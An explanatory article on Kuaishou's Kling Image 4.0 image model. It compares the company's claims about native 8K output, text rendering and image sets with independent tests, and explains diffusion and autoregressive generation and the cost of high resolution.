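# Kling Image 4.0: Kuaishou's image generator with native 8K output

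## What did Kuaishou launch in November 2026?

Kling Image 4.0 is an AI model that creates and edits pictures from written instructions. The Chinese company Kuaishou released it on the evening of 17 November 2026. According to Kuaishou, the model generates images at 8K resolution (about 8,000 pixels across), makes up to ten matching images from one instruction, and can place up to 2,000 characters of text in a single picture.

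Kuaishou, which runs one of China's largest short-video apps, started its video and image generation business, Kling AI, in June 2024 with a video model. By July 2025, according to the Shanghai government's *Video generation AI creating new niche* (2025), more than 45 million creators had used Kling to make over 200 million videos and 400 million images, and the service had more than 20,000 enterprise customers. These totals are well over a year old, but people were already making about twice as many images as videos on a service known mainly for video.

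A user's instruction to such a model is called a prompt, and making a picture from a written prompt alone is text-to-image generation. Kling AI's *ai image generation guide* (2025), an introduction for beginners, also describes a second function, in which the user adds a reference image and the model produces something related to it. A shop owner might type "a red teapot on a wooden table in morning light" and receive a picture of an invented teapot. If the owner adds a photograph of a teapot from the shop's stock, the model has something specific to copy. Developers train these models on very large numbers of pictures with descriptions attached, and the models learn which shapes, colours and textures tend to go with which words. Running the same prompt twice normally gives two different pictures, which is a nuisance for anyone who needs the same character or product to appear in several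 images.

Users can access Kling Image 4.0 through Creative Studio, Kling's own website, or through an API (application programming interface). In Creative Studio, they type a prompt and view the result. The API lets other companies use the model in their own products, such as a design app or an online shop, and pay for that use. Both routes were open at launch, according to Kling AI's announcement, *Meet Kling Image 4.0* (2026). *可灵AI发布Kling Image 4.0图像模型 支持原生8K图像生成* (2026), a Beijing Business Today report on the financial portal Eastmoney (东方财富网), also states that the API opened to enterprise customers and developers at launch.

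Kuaishou launched Kling Image 4.0 on 17 November 2026, although some pages are dated 18 November. National Business Daily published a short item, *可灵AI全新一代图像创作模型Kling Image 4.0正式上线* (温, 2026), at 23:29 Beijing time on 17 November, after its reporter noticed that the model had gone live that evening. The company's English press release has a Beijing dateline of 17 November, and European Business Magazine carried it at 23:59 Beijing time as *Kling AI Launches Kling Image 4.0 with Photographic Realism and Native 8K* (2026). Kling's own English post followed about two hours later, when it was already 18 November in China.

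Kling Image 4.0 produces only still pictures, though Kuaishou suggests using them as a starting point for video. It is separate from the similarly named Kling 4.0, which generates video clips of up to 30 seconds in one go. Kuaishou opened the Kling 4.0 API on the evening of 21 October, as 爱范儿's *Kling 4.0 API正式首发* (2026) reported.

### The announced functions

The full press release, on LiveNews.co.nz's *Kling AI Launches Kling Image 4.0 with Photographic Realism and Native 8K* (2026) page, gives the intended users as everyday creators and professionals in filmmaking, advertising, marketing and design. For these users Kling AI announced three main upgrades:

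- Light, skin and materials look closer to an unedited photograph, and the model can generate images natively at 8K, which in ordinary usage means without a second program enlarging them afterwards.
- A single image can hold up to 2,000 characters of text, with better handling of small type and complicated layouts.
- One prompt can yield a set of up to ten images with a common style and subject, or one very tall "long-form" image that holds a complete product page or website design.

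The second and third upgrades extend features that Kling's previous image model, Image 3.0, already had in some form. The technology site Leiphone (雷峰网) tried the new model and compared the two versions in *当 Kling Image 4.0 自己出设计方案，生图的门槛又变了！*. Image 3.0 could produce connected image sets and rework part of a picture. It could also draw decorative lettering, but the user could only describe the style in words. In 4.0 the user can select and change the text in an existing picture, add new text, choose a font from a list, or upload a sample of lettering for the model to follow. For designers this may matter more than the headline numbers, since changing one word on a poster is much more common than filling it with 2,000 characters.

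Kuaishou also announced smaller functions. Several appear in the press release or the launch post, and others in later coverage of company material, such as TechNode's *Kuaishou launches Kling Image 4.0 with native 8K generation* (2026) and Laguilles's *Kling launches Image 4.0 with native 8K generation* (2026), written for the trade site IT Brief.

| Function | What Kuaishou announced | Where it appears |
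|---|---|---|
| Output sizes | 2K, 4K and 8K | Laguilles |
| Colour grading | More than 110 presets; colour matching from a reference image | Kling AI |
| Fonts | More than 70 presets; users can upload a reference for the lettering | LiveNews.co.nz, TechNode |
| Languages for text in images | English, Japanese, Korean, Spanish, Portuguese, simplified Chinese, traditional Chinese | LiveNews.co.nz |
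| Editing | Changes to wording and font in a generated image; separate layers for text and pictures | LiveNews.co.nz |
| Prompt length | Up to 15,000 tokens | 东方财富网, Laguilles |
| Reference images | Guidance on relative size, position and spatial layout | Laguilles |
| Group portraits | More variety in faces, body types, ages and poses | LiveNews.co.nz |
| Planning of image sets | Camera shots for storyboards, angles and selling points for products, page structure for presentations | LiveNews.co.nz |

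In film and photography, colour grading means shifting the colours of a whole picture towards a chosen mood, such as the faded greens of old film stock. Kling Image 4.0 users can pick a preset or upload a picture whose look they like, and the model extracts the uploaded picture's palette and grading characteristics. An agency could use this to match a new picture to an existing campaign without describing the colours in words.

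The prompt limit of 15,000 tokens is roughly 11,000 English words, since a token is a small unit of text, commonly about three-quarters of a word. Hardly anyone will write a prompt that long by hand, but the limit leaves room to paste in a complete brief, with all the copy for a product page and a separate description of each shot in a storyboard.

The entry on group portraits answers a familiar complaint about image generators, which tend to give everyone in a crowd nearly the same face.

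### Company statements and independent reporting

Almost everything in that list comes from Kuaishou. The company distributed its English release through Media OutReach Newswire, a paid service, with a notice that the issuer is "solely responsible for the content". LiveNews.co.nz carried it in full, and European Business Magazine ran it under the same headline in a section for wire material. *可灵AI发布全新Kling Image 4.0，AA榜单排名超越Nano Banana* (杨, 2026), published on the technology site DoNews, is a longer Chinese version of the same text, with the same closing phrase about "production-grade delivery". 温 observes that the model was live, then summarizes the company's feature list.

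Other outlets attribute more of the claims to the company. TechNode attributes the text, language and font figures to Kuaishou, but its item summarises a Leiphone report and includes no testing. Laguilles, writing two weeks after the launch, attributes many of the functions to Kling but still follows the company's account closely. A reader who finds the 2,000-character figure in six places is therefore seeing the same company claim each time.

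The versions describe native 8K differently. Kuaishou's English release calls it a first for the whole industry, and 杨 repeats this, but the release offers no evidence for the claim, such as a survey of what rival models can do. Beijing Business Today, on 东方财富网, writes that the model supports native 8K "for the first time", which could mean only a first for Kling. In the summary of upgrades in its own launch post, Kling AI says only that native 8K generation "is now available". The English release also claims a "leading position" in the ranking by Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, which 杨's article gives as sixth place.

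Independent evidence from the first week comes mainly from two hands-on tests, one by Leiphone and one by the technology outlet Zhidx. 毕 (2026) published the Zhidx test, *首发实测Kling Image 4.0*, on the evening after the launch. 毕 attributes the 8K, 2,000-character and ten-image figures to Kuaishou, then describes what the model did with Zhidx's own tasks, which included portraits and landscapes, a wedding photograph in several art styles, a costume change for a video-game character, a laptop product page, and storyboards.

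The two tests show that some of the announced functions, image sets and long-form pages, worked for people outside the company within days of the launch. Both testers gave the model a short story and got back a ten-image storyboard. Both also supplied a product photograph (Leiphone's was of a five-yuan baked sweet potato) and got back a long page with headings, pictures and sales copy.

The tests provide less evidence for the other two headline figures. 毕 enlarged parts of a portrait to examine the 8K output and found that hair and clothing kept their texture, but gave no pixel dimensions for the file. The magazine poster in the same test called for about 400 Chinese characters of body text, a fifth of the advertised maximum, and the model made some mistakes when the text was long and dense. The 2,000-character figure therefore remains a company claim about how much text the model will accept,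 not a promise that it will render 2,000 characters correctly.

Both articles are also fairly favorable to the product, and both judge the images by eye, mostly from one result per task. That is enough to show that a function exists, but not to estimate its success rate, which someone planning to make several hundred product images would want to know.

### What Kuaishou left undisclosed

The press release does not give the model's size or exact pixel dimensions, describe the training data, or link to a technical report. Searches in early December 2026 found no user guide, release note or API document for Kling Image 4.0 that provides this information. Kuaishou did publish a user guide for the previous version. Kling AI's *Kling IMAGE 3.0 Model User Guide* states, for example, that Image 3.0 accepts up to ten reference images.

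A guide for 4.0 may exist even though the menu above the launch post links to image guides only up to version 3.0. The video guides in the same menu also stop at 3.0, weeks after Kling 4.0 became available, so the menu may be out of date. Search engines can also take time to index new pages.

Laguilles lists 2K, 4K and 8K as output options but doesn't give a width and height for any of them. This is the most immediate problem for a buyer, because a printer needs the pixel dimensions before accepting a billboard job. On a television or monitor, 8K means 7,680 by 4,320 pixels, or about 33 million. A square image with sides of 7,680 pixels would have about 59 million, and a tall product page could be almost any size, depending on which side the company measures. The release also doesn't specify whether all ten images in a set, or a long-form page, can be generated at full 8K.

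The text limit is also ambiguous. Chinese coverage gives it as 2,000 字 (written characters), and the English release lists a single limit of 2,000 "characters" for all seven language options. That is the length of a short article in Chinese, where one character is often a whole word or a large part of one, but only about 330 words in English if letters and spaces count as characters.

Model size means the number of parameters, the values set during training. Knowing it would give outsiders a rough idea of what the model costs to run, but would make little practical difference to customers who pay for images through the Creative Studio or the API. A technical report would be more useful, because developers use such reports to explain how a model works and how they tested it. Without one, the public account of the design is brief and comes from marketing material, in which Kling AI describes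 "a single autoregressive framework" that both understands and generates images.

The lack of information about training data affects the professional users Kuaishou names in its release. An advertiser may want to know which photographs, artworks and typefaces the model was trained on, and whether their owners agreed, before using its images in a paid campaign. TechNode calls the 70-odd preset fonts "commercial fonts", which suggests that Kuaishou intended the lettering for business use, but this does not establish what rights a customer has in the finished image.

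## How does Kling Image 4.0 turn a prompt into an image?

The "single autoregressive framework" in Kling AI's launch post is the basis of what the company calls a "Native Unified Understanding and Generation Architecture". Visual understanding means extracting information from a picture, such as which objects it contains, where they are and what text is on a label. Many image generators use separately trained networks for understanding and generation, but Kuaishou claims that a single model now does both.

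In Chinese coverage, 毕 writes that the core is a single Transformer, unlike systems that join a language model to a diffusion model, and that Kuaishou has added planning and "agentic" functions for complicated tasks. 杨's version of the launch text is more guarded, describing the design only as one that "explores" merging understanding with generation.

A Transformer is the kind of neural network behind today's chatbots. It works on a sequence of tokens, which can represent pieces of a picture or of text. Each layer uses a calculation called attention to determine how much every token should draw on the others. A Transformer can generate images by diffusion or by autoregression, so we can't tell from the term alone how Kling makes a picture.

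### Diffusion

A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it gradually. To train one, developers mix pictures with noise in varying proportions, and the network learns to predict the difference between the noise and the picture. In flow matching, a common version of the method, the mixture is

xₜ = (1 − t) · x + t · ε

where x is the clean picture, ε is the noise, and t runs from 0 (all picture) to 1 (all noise). The network receives xₜ, the value of t and a description of the picture, and learns to predict ε − x. Generation then runs backwards from noise:

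1. A text encoder, often a language model, converts the prompt into lists of numbers.
2. The program fills a canvas with random noise, so t is 1.
3. The network predicts ε − x for the whole canvas, using attention to draw on the encoded prompt.
4. The program subtracts a small part of that prediction. With 50 steps it subtracts one fiftieth, and t falls to 0.98.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until t reaches 0.

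All parts of the picture form together, usually with the rough layout first and the fine texture later. If the prompt mentions a red teapot, the encoded words influence the prediction at every step, so the noise gradually becomes an image of a red teapot.

Most current models do this on a compressed version of the picture, because processing every pixel takes a lot of computation. *HunyuanImage 3.0 Technical Report* (Tencent Hunyuan Foundation Model Team, 2025) describes a compressor that shortens each side of an image 16-fold and stores 32 numbers at each position. This reduces a 1,024 × 1,024 pixel image from about 3.1 million colour values to a 64 × 64 grid with about 131,000 numbers. A decoder turns the finished grid back into pixels.

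### Autoregression

An autoregressive model handles a picture much as a chatbot handles a sentence. It first needs a way of writing pictures as tokens, which a separate program, the tokenizer, provides. For a 1,024 × 1,024 image the tokenizer works as follows:

1. It divides the image into patches of 16 × 16 pixels. Since 1,024 ÷ 16 = 64, there are 64 × 64 = 4,096 patches.
2. It replaces each patch with the number of the closest entry in a codebook, a fixed list of visual patterns that it learned in training. The image is now a list of 4,096 tokens.

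(This is slightly simplified. A real tokenizer also takes in neighbouring pixels, so a token isn't an exact tile of the picture.)

During training, the Transformer processes descriptions followed by image tokens and learns to predict each token from everything before it. To generate a new picture, it receives only the prompt. It calculates a probability for every codebook entry, and the program draws one entry as the first image token. The model then predicts the second token from the prompt and the first, the third from the prompt and the first two, and so on through all 4,096, normally row by row from the top left. Written as a formula, the probability of a complete image is

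p(z₁, …, z₄₀₉₆ | prompt) = p(z₁ | prompt) × p(z₂ | prompt, z₁) × … × p(z₄₀₉₆ | prompt, z₁, …, z₄₀₉₅)

where z₁ is the first token. Finally, a decoder converts the grid of tokens into pixels. The random draws are one reason why the same prompt gives a different picture each time.

*Emu3.5* (2025), from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, uses the same dimensions, with a codebook of 131,072 entries. Choosing one entry takes 17 bits, whereas the 256 pixels in a patch take 6,144 bits in ordinary 24-bit colour. The decoder therefore has to fill in a lot of fine detail from what it learned in training.

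The same Transformer can also interpret images. Given an image's tokens followed by a question, it predicts the words of an answer. To edit a picture, it takes the original picture's tokens followed by the instruction, then predicts the tokens of a new picture. Memory limits how long these sequences can be. Emu3.5 can process up to 32,768 tokens at a time, which eight images of this size would fill. The token count also rises with the number of pixels, which is a serious problem for a model with 8K output.

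### Three published designs

Kuaishou's phrase "a single autoregressive framework" could describe several different architectures. Tencent's team, for example, says HunyuanImage 3.0 unifies understanding and generation "within an autoregressive framework", but *HunyuanImage 3.0 Technical Report* explains that the model predicts one token at a time only for text. It produces images by diffusion inside the same Transformer, where every position in the image can use information from every other.

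Kuaishou's OneRec Team describes a third variant in *Kelix Technical Report* (2026). A language model predicts image tokens in order, then passes its internal results to a separate diffusion model, which renders the picture. The OneRec Team is not the Kling team, and its report doesn't connect Kelix to Kling Image 4.0.

| Model | Core | How the image content arises | What produces the pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
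| HunyuanImage 3.0 | One Transformer with over 80 billion parameters, about 13 billion active per token | Diffusion, all positions together | Decoder of the image compressor |
| Emu3.5 | One Transformer with 34.1 billion parameters | Token prediction in order, with an optional parallel method | Token decoder, or an optional diffusion decoder |
| Kelix | Language model with 8 billion parameters | Prediction in order, several tokens per patch | Separate diffusion model |
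| Kling Image 4.0 | Single Transformer, according to 毕; size undisclosed | "Autoregressive", according to Kling AI; method undisclosed | Undisclosed |

The first three rows come from technical reports, but anything about Kling beyond the last row is inference. 毕 contrasts Kling's design with a language model joined to a diffusion model, which makes a Kelix-like design less likely. It doesn't rule one out, because the OneRec Team calls Kelix "fully discrete" and autoregressive even though it has a diffusion renderer. Tencent's design also remains possible, since it uses one Transformer as both the language model and the diffusion model. Kuaishou's wording most plainly suggests something close to Emu3.5, which predicts image tokens in sequence. That is probably the best guess, but the wording is too vague for much confidence.

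The published models show that a unified design can produce competitive images. Tencent's team had more than 100 professional evaluators compare HunyuanImage 3.0 with rivals on 1,000 prompts, using one image per model for each prompt, without cherry-picking. The team reports relative win rates of 1.17% against ByteDance's Seedream 4.0, 2.64% against Google's Nano Banana and 5.00% against OpenAI's GPT-Image. With 1,000 prompts, a lead of one or two points could easily be chance, so it is fair to say that HunyuanImage 3.0 was about level with the leading models of September 2025. The field has advanced since then, and these results don't show where Kling Image 4.0 ranks today.

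### Long instructions and reference images

In a system with separate parts, the diffusion model receives only what the text encoder passes on. If the prompt describes a blue cup to the left of a red book, and the encoder's output doesn't preserve which colour belongs to which object, the diffusion model can't recover that information. In a shared Transformer, the same layers process the prompt and produce the image, so training on images can improve how they process the words. According to Leiphone, this is the purpose of Kling's design, which is meant to handle understanding and generation in the same context.

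The advantage may be smaller than it sounds, because modern diffusion models often use a capable language model as their encoder and can attend to the encoded form of every word. Developers can also train the encoder and the diffusion model together.

A shared model can also write text before it generates an image. Tencent trained HunyuanImage 3.0 on examples that put written reasoning between the request and the picture, so the model first expands a short prompt into a detailed description. Its training captions ranged from about 30 to 1,000 words. Similar training might help Kling make use of its 15,000-token prompt limit, though Kuaishou hasn't described any.

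Edits should benefit from having the reference picture and the instruction in one sequence, because the model can draw directly on the part that holds the shop's actual teapot when it generates the new picture. But tokens discard information. The OneRec Team calculates that when a tokenizer with 65,536 codebook entries replaces a patch's usual numerical description with a single token, it reduces about 2 kilobytes to 16 bits. Details such as small lettering or the exact shape of a face could be lost.

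Kelix reduces the loss by giving each patch eight tokens from smaller codebooks, for a total of 104 bits. It scored 86.7 on OCRBench, a test of reading text in pictures, compared with 70.4 for the best earlier model of its type. Tencent's team instead fed reference pictures through two encoders at once, the image compressor and a second network for recognising content. Nobody outside Kuaishou knows how Kling handles this problem, though its solution may be the most important part of the design for customers who want their own product reproduced accurately.

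If sharing helps with long prompts and edits, unified models should beat systems with separate parts at these tasks. Alibaba's Qwen-Image, which joins a language model to a diffusion model, is a useful comparison because both *Emu3.5* and *Kelix Technical Report* include it. Higher scores are better throughout.

| Test | Unified model | Qwen-Image |
|---|---|---|
| English words in two to five places (CVTG-2K) | Emu3.5: 91.2% correct | 82.9% correct |
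| Long English text (LongText-Bench) | Emu3.5: 0.976 | 0.943 |
| Long Chinese text (LongText-Bench) | Emu3.5: 0.928 | 0.946 |
| Edits to a picture (ImgEdit) | Emu3.5: 4.41 | 4.35 (editing version) |
| Objects, counts, colours and positions (GenEval) | Kelix: 87.6 | 87.0 |
| Longer, denser descriptions (DPG-Bench) | Kelix: 85.5 | 88.3 |

The unified models win four of the six comparisons, but only the first by a wide margin. They lose on long Chinese text and on dense descriptions, which are close to what Kuaishou advertises for Kling Image 4.0. The unified models' developers ran or compiled these comparisons, so any bias would probably favour their own models.

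A unified design doesn't guarantee quality either. BAGEL, another unified model from 2025, scored 82 on GenEval but only 3.20 on the editing test. These results can't isolate the effect of architecture because the models also differ in size and training data. For example, the Kelix table lists Qwen-Image at 27 billion parameters and Kelix at 8 billion. Still, the results suggest that buyers should give little weight to the word "unified" and test the model on real jobs.

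### Speed and accumulated errors

The main drawback of generating tokens in order is speed. A 1,024 × 1,024 image needs 4,096 predictions, and each must wait for the one before it to finish. At an illustrative 100 tokens per second, that would take about 41 seconds. A diffusion model does more work in each step because it processes the whole picture, but it needs far fewer steps, and graphics chips are good at doing many calculations at once.

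Generating images token by token was slow, so the Emu3.5 Team gave the finished model a short extra round of training, called Discrete Diffusion Adaptation. The adapted model starts with a complete set of noisy image tokens and corrects them together over several steps, which brings it much closer to a diffusion model. It still generates text one token at a time. The team reports that the adaptation makes image generation about 20 times faster without loss of quality. If Kling generates tokens in order, Kuaishou probably needed some kind of shortcut too.

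Diffusion has also become faster, and a unified model has to compete with the faster versions. Further training cut Emu3.5's optional diffusion decoder from 50 steps to 4, and Tencent's team reduced HunyuanImage 3.0 to between 4 and 8 network evaluations per picture.

The second drawback is that mistakes carry forward. Once the program has drawn a token, the model fits everything later around it. An early token that puts a shoulder slightly too far to the left can shift the whole arm, and a wrong stroke near the top of a Chinese character leaves no correct way to finish it. Training makes this worse because the model learns to predict from the tokens of real pictures, while in use it predicts from its own output, which may contain errors that were absent from training.

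Small error rates add up over thousands of tokens. If each token independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a visible mistake, the chance of generating all 4,096 tokens without one would be 0.9999⁴⁰⁹⁶, or about 66%, so about a third of the images would contain a flaw. Real errors aren't independent, and many are harmless, but this calculation shows why long sequences are hard to generate without mistakes. Diffusion partly avoids this problem because it can adjust every part of the picture at each step, although it rarely changes the overall layout late in the process.

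The errors testers found in Kling Image 4.0 don't show which method it uses, because both kinds of model make such mistakes. 毕 saw wrong characters in dense text, and Leiphone saw faces change slightly from one storyboard image to the next.

### Planning and additional stages

"Agentic" usually describes software that carries out a task in several steps, choosing each one based on the results so far. An agentic image model might write a plan, generate a picture, compare it with the request and correct any mistakes. Kuaishou has said that Kling Image 4.0 plans the content of each picture in an image set, but hasn't said whether the model also checks its own output.

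*Visual-Aware CoT*, by Ye, Liu and colleagues, presents a method for keeping people and objects faithful to several reference pictures at once. Five of the eight authors belong to the Kling team. In their method, a unified model plans the picture, then repeatedly refines the visual result. They built one dataset of plans and another of corrections, trained on both, and then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for better results. The correction phase would also help somewhat with errors that carry forward, but it requires generating the picture more than once. The researchers don't say that the method is part of any Kling product.

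Kuaishou's earlier work also shows that a system described as "unified" can have separate parts. aicatnews' *Kling-Omni Technical Report*, a third-party summary of the company's paper on a video system, praises a "unified architecture" that integrates perception, reasoning and generation. But that system has a separate program that rewrites the prompt, a generator, and a super-resolution stage that enlarges the result and adds detail. Kling Image 4.0 may work quite differently, but even with a single Transformer at its core, it could use other programs before and after it, including one that enlarges the picture.

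## What does native 8K mean, and when does it help?

Kuaishou calls Kling Image 4.0's 8K output "native", a word it has previously defined only for video. According to Kling AI's *World's First Native 4K Image-to-Video AI* (2026), native resolution means that the model calculates every pixel of the final frame during the initial generation, whereas upscaling stretches a smaller frame. Customers could reasonably expect "native" to mean the same thing for still images, so it would matter if Kling Image 4.0 relied on an upscaler.

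The simplest upscalers blend neighbouring pixels, which makes the picture larger but softer. AI upscalers add detail based on what they have learned from other pictures. Going from 4K to 8K doubles each side, so the upscaler has to supply three of every four pixels. Enlarging a 1,024-pixel square to an 8,192-pixel square means supplying 63 of every 64. If a face in the smaller picture is only 20 pixels wide, it contains almost no information about the eyelashes, so the upscaler has to guess what they look like.

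Some methods fall between the two. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *FreeScale*, took SDXL, an open diffusion model trained on 1,024-pixel squares, and used it to make 8,192-pixel squares without any further training:

1. SDXL generates the picture at its normal size.
2. The program enlarges the picture, which blurs it.
3. The program adds noise, which hides the blurred texture but leaves the layout recognisable.
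4. SDXL removes the noise at the larger size, following the prompt again, and draws new detail as it does so.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the picture reaches full size.

The generator draws the final detail itself, but it works from an enlarged draft. A company could call this native generation, but it would count as upscaling under Kling AI's definition for video. Kuaishou hasn't said whether Kling Image 4.0 works in stages like this.

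### The cost of 33 million pixels

Developers have a strong reason to start with a small image. The table assumes one token per patch of 16 × 16 pixels, a patch size common in published models.

| Image | Pixels | Tokens | Token pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 × 1,024 | 1.05 million | 4,096 | 16.8 million |
| 4K (3,840 × 2,160) | 8.3 million | 32,400 | 1.05 billion |
| 8K (7,680 × 4,320) | 33.2 million | 129,600 | 16.8 billion |

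An 8K image has 4 times as many pixels as a 4K image and about 32 times as many as a 1,024 × 1,024 image. Full attention relates every token to every other, so its computation grows roughly with the square of the pixel count. Attention at 8K therefore takes 16 times as much computation as at 4K, and about 1,000 times as much as at 1,024 × 1,024.

If a model generated 100 tokens per second, one at a time, an 8K image would take almost 22 minutes and the small square would take 41 seconds. The 8K image would also need about four times as many tokens as Emu3.5 can process at once.

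Chen, He and colleagues (2026) measured some of these computing demands in *PixVerve*, when they tried to extend existing models to 100 megapixels. Their full-attention version of FLUX.2-klein-base-4B, a fairly small diffusion model, needed eight graphics processors to generate a single picture, and took over 100 seconds for a 4,096-pixel square and over 1,200 seconds for an 8,192-pixel square. Training it at 8K for a quarter of one pass through the data used more than 10,000 processor-hours. After that short training, the model still failed at 8K, where its score for including the requested objects correctly was 0.42, compared with 8.53 at 4K.

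The same team tried two ways to reduce computation. One was window attention, in which each image token draws only on its neighbours and a sparse sample of distant tokens. With a 4 × 4 grid of windows, the model processes about an eighth of the token pairs. At 4K this saved roughly 32 seconds per picture, but the object score fell to 5.34, about where it had been before any extra training. The researchers suspect the score fell because the model had learned with full attention, so a model built with windows from the start might do better.

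The other was to use larger patches. With patches of 128 × 128 pixels, an 8,192-pixel square has only 4,096 tokens, as many as the small square in the table. A second, lighter network restores the fine detail inside each patch. This version took 70 seconds on one processor at 8K, which makes an 8K service look commercially plausible. However, the larger patches weakened the fine detail that people want 8K for.

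Developers can also compress the picture more before generating it, or change the attention calculation so that the computation it needs grows in proportion to the number of tokens. 8K would then take 4 times as much computation as 4K, instead of 16 times. *Spatial Gram Alignment for Ultra-High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, a paper from May 2026, describes SANA, a model that combines both methods to produce 4K images efficiently. The paper also describes UltraPixel, which uses a chain of diffusion models to build up the detail. Kuaishou hasn't disclosed which of these methods it uses, if any.

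### Why a large file can lack detail

Pixel dimensions don't show how much detail an image contains, because anyone can enlarge a phone snapshot to 7,680 × 4,320. File size is a poor guide too. Compression shrinks smooth areas more than textured ones, but random noise takes up even more space than real texture.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) proposed measuring fine detail directly in *Diffusion-4K*, using a texture measure called the GLCM score and the compression ratio. Chen and colleagues used the GLCM score at 8K, along with a fidelity score based on an AI model's check for visible faults such as distorted objects and repeated patterns. Higher is better in every column.

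| Method at 8,192 × 8,192 | Texture | Fidelity | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinFusion | 0.177 | 7.797 | 6.271 |
| DemoFusion | 0.514 | 6.966 | 6.031 |
| L2P, without 8K training | 0.363 | 7.592 | 5.590 |
| L2P, with 8K training and larger patches | 1.122 | 5.310 | 5.569 |

LinFusion's pictures have the best aesthetics score and the least texture, so they probably look good as a whole but flat up close. The version of L2P trained for 8K has by far the most texture and the lowest fidelity, which suggests that much of its detail is faulty. Training at 8K evidently doesn't guarantee a better picture.

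Part of the problem is a shortage of large training images. *4KLSDB* (2026) describes existing 4K collections as fragmented and in some cases partly closed, and 100-megapixel pictures are scarcer still. Chen and colleagues assembled 95,735 training images of that size, but they had to make up for the shortage by using an AI upscaler to enlarge smaller pictures two or four times along each side. A model trained on upscaled pictures generates every pixel at full size but may still reproduce the way an upscaler renders skin or grass.

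Adding "8K" to a prompt doesn't increase the image's resolution, which depends on the output setting. The sample prompts in *Backend-Agnostic Sparse Attention for Fast High-Resolution Visual Generation* (2026) include phrases such as "ultra HD, 8K" next to "cinematic lighting", where the term describes a style.

Users who want to check an 8K image from Kling can do the following:

1. Read the pixel dimensions in the file's properties, then view the picture at 100% zoom. A full-HD screen that shows the whole image has room for only one pixel in 16.
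2. Look for repeated leaves, bricks, windows or people. Models often duplicate things when they work beyond their training size. Qiu and colleagues found extra eyes and noses at 4,096 × 4,096 until they added a further correction.
3. Examine small faces and background lettering. A sharp stroke in a character that doesn't exist is false detail.
4. Shrink the image to a quarter of its width, enlarge the copy with a good AI upscaler, and compare it with the original.

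The fourth check is the most useful, and it works best blind. A colleague can show 20 pairs of close-ups in random order and ask which image in each pair is the original. Someone guessing will get 15 or more right only about 2% of the time. If nobody can do better than guessing, the 8K version offers little that an upscaler couldn't add to a 2K image.

These checks can't prove that an image is native, since a good upscaler might pass them and a native generator might fail. Most buyers only need to know whether the label on their product is still correct at full size, and both native generation and upscaling can get that wrong.

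### Zhidx's enlarged portrait

The closest thing to a public test of the 8K output is by 毕, who asked for a realistic portrait of a young Chinese woman and enlarged her face and leather jacket. Her hair, clothing and skin held up well, and the skin had natural changes between light and dark. But 毕 noticed slight flaws in the realism of the woman and her surroundings, which more pixels wouldn't have fixed.

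毕 also generated four landscapes, including a misty valley, a snowy mountain at sunrise and a desert at sunset, and asked for lighting in the style of the photographer Li Xueliang. The results looked close to real landscape photography, with gentle transitions between mist, ridges and sky. They are weaker evidence about resolution because the article shows no close-ups. Errors are also hard to spot in landscapes, since no viewer knows where each rock should be, so a street full of shop signs would have been a harder test.

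Readers can't repeat the inspection from the article because it shows the full portrait at only 1,060 × 1,416 pixels, less than 5% of the pixels in a standard 8K frame. Kuaishou's own samples are larger, but the portraits and film-style pictures near the top of Kling AI's launch post load at widths of 2,640 to 5,280 pixels, still below 8K.

A more general weakness of launch reviews like this one is that the reviewer chooses what to show, and 毕 gives no count of attempts. If only 30% of a model's pictures are good, a reviewer who makes five and publishes the best will have a good one to show 83% of the time, while a customer who makes just one will be disappointed 70% of the time.

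The article covered more than a dozen tasks and appeared on the evening after the launch, so Zhidx may have had early access. That would be normal for a launch review, but Kuaishou might then have helped choose the tasks. The test is decent evidence that Kling Image 4.0 can produce a finely textured portrait, but 毕 didn't compare the portrait with an upscaled copy, so it doesn't show whether native 8K is better than upscaling.

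### Print, billboards and cropping

In its English release on LiveNews.co.nz, Kuaishou recommends 8K for close-up views, heavy cropping, large displays and outdoor advertising. According to the Chinese version by 杨, 8K also suits fine printing, where it can overcome noise, blur and lost detail.

Printers commonly ask for 300 pixels per inch for anything people will hold. At that density, an 8K image measures 25.6 × 14.4 inches, or about 65 × 37 cm. A 4K image measures about 33 × 18 cm, enough for most of a magazine page.

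Larger prints usually hang farther away, so they need fewer pixels per inch. A common rule of thumb is that a person with normal eyesight can distinguish details about one arcminute across, which is a sixtieth of a degree. The number of pixels needed across a picture is then roughly

width of the picture ÷ (0.00029 × viewing distance)

with both lengths in the same unit. At 30 cm this works out at about 290 pixels per inch, close to the printers' standard.

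| Use | Viewing distance | Pixels needed across | Sufficient setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A4 page, sideways | 30 cm | 3,400 | 4K |
| A2 poster, sideways | 30 cm | 6,800 | 8K |
| The same poster | 1 m | 2,000 | 2K |
| Exhibition wall, 3 m wide | 1.5 m | 6,900 | 8K |
| Roadside billboard, 12 m wide | 30 m | 1,400 | 2K |

By this rule, outdoor advertising is the weakest reason to pay for 8K. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that human vision amounts to 576 megapixels over a 120-degree field, which implies about 0.3 arcminutes per pixel. By that stricter standard, the billboard would need about 4,600 pixels across, a little more than 4K provides. 8K is more useful for a poster in a bus shelter, where people stand right in front of it.

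Cropping is a stronger reason to use 8K. A designer can cut an 8K image into four separate 4K pictures, or keep just a sixteenth of its area and still fill a full-HD screen. They could generate one wide kitchen scene and crop the teapot, the window and the breakfast table into separate advertisements with matching light. The detail has to be real, though, because a crop turns the background of the original into the subject of a new picture.

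2K is normally enough for phone screens, web pages and ordinary slides. A full-height vertical crop from a 4K image is 1,215 × 2,160 pixels, which exceeds the 1,080 × 1,920 of a typical phone advertisement. A still that will become the first frame of a 4K video needs only 3,840 × 2,160 pixels, unless the editor plans to zoom into it beforehand.

High resolution also makes experiments expensive. Kling AI recommends testing video prompts with low-resolution drafts before making a 4K master, and the same approach makes sense for images. But a second run rarely reproduces the first, so a designer who likes a 2K draft would have to either use it as a reference for the 8K version and check what changed, or upscale the draft.

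### The "industry first" claim

The Chinese company SenseTime had already announced a model with native 8K output, and was selling access to it, before Kuaishou launched its own. Kuaishou's claim to an industry first is a little easier to defend in 杨's Chinese text, which uses 业内率先, roughly "ahead of the industry", because many image services have a lower maximum resolution. ByteDance's Seedream 5.5, for example, stops at 4K.

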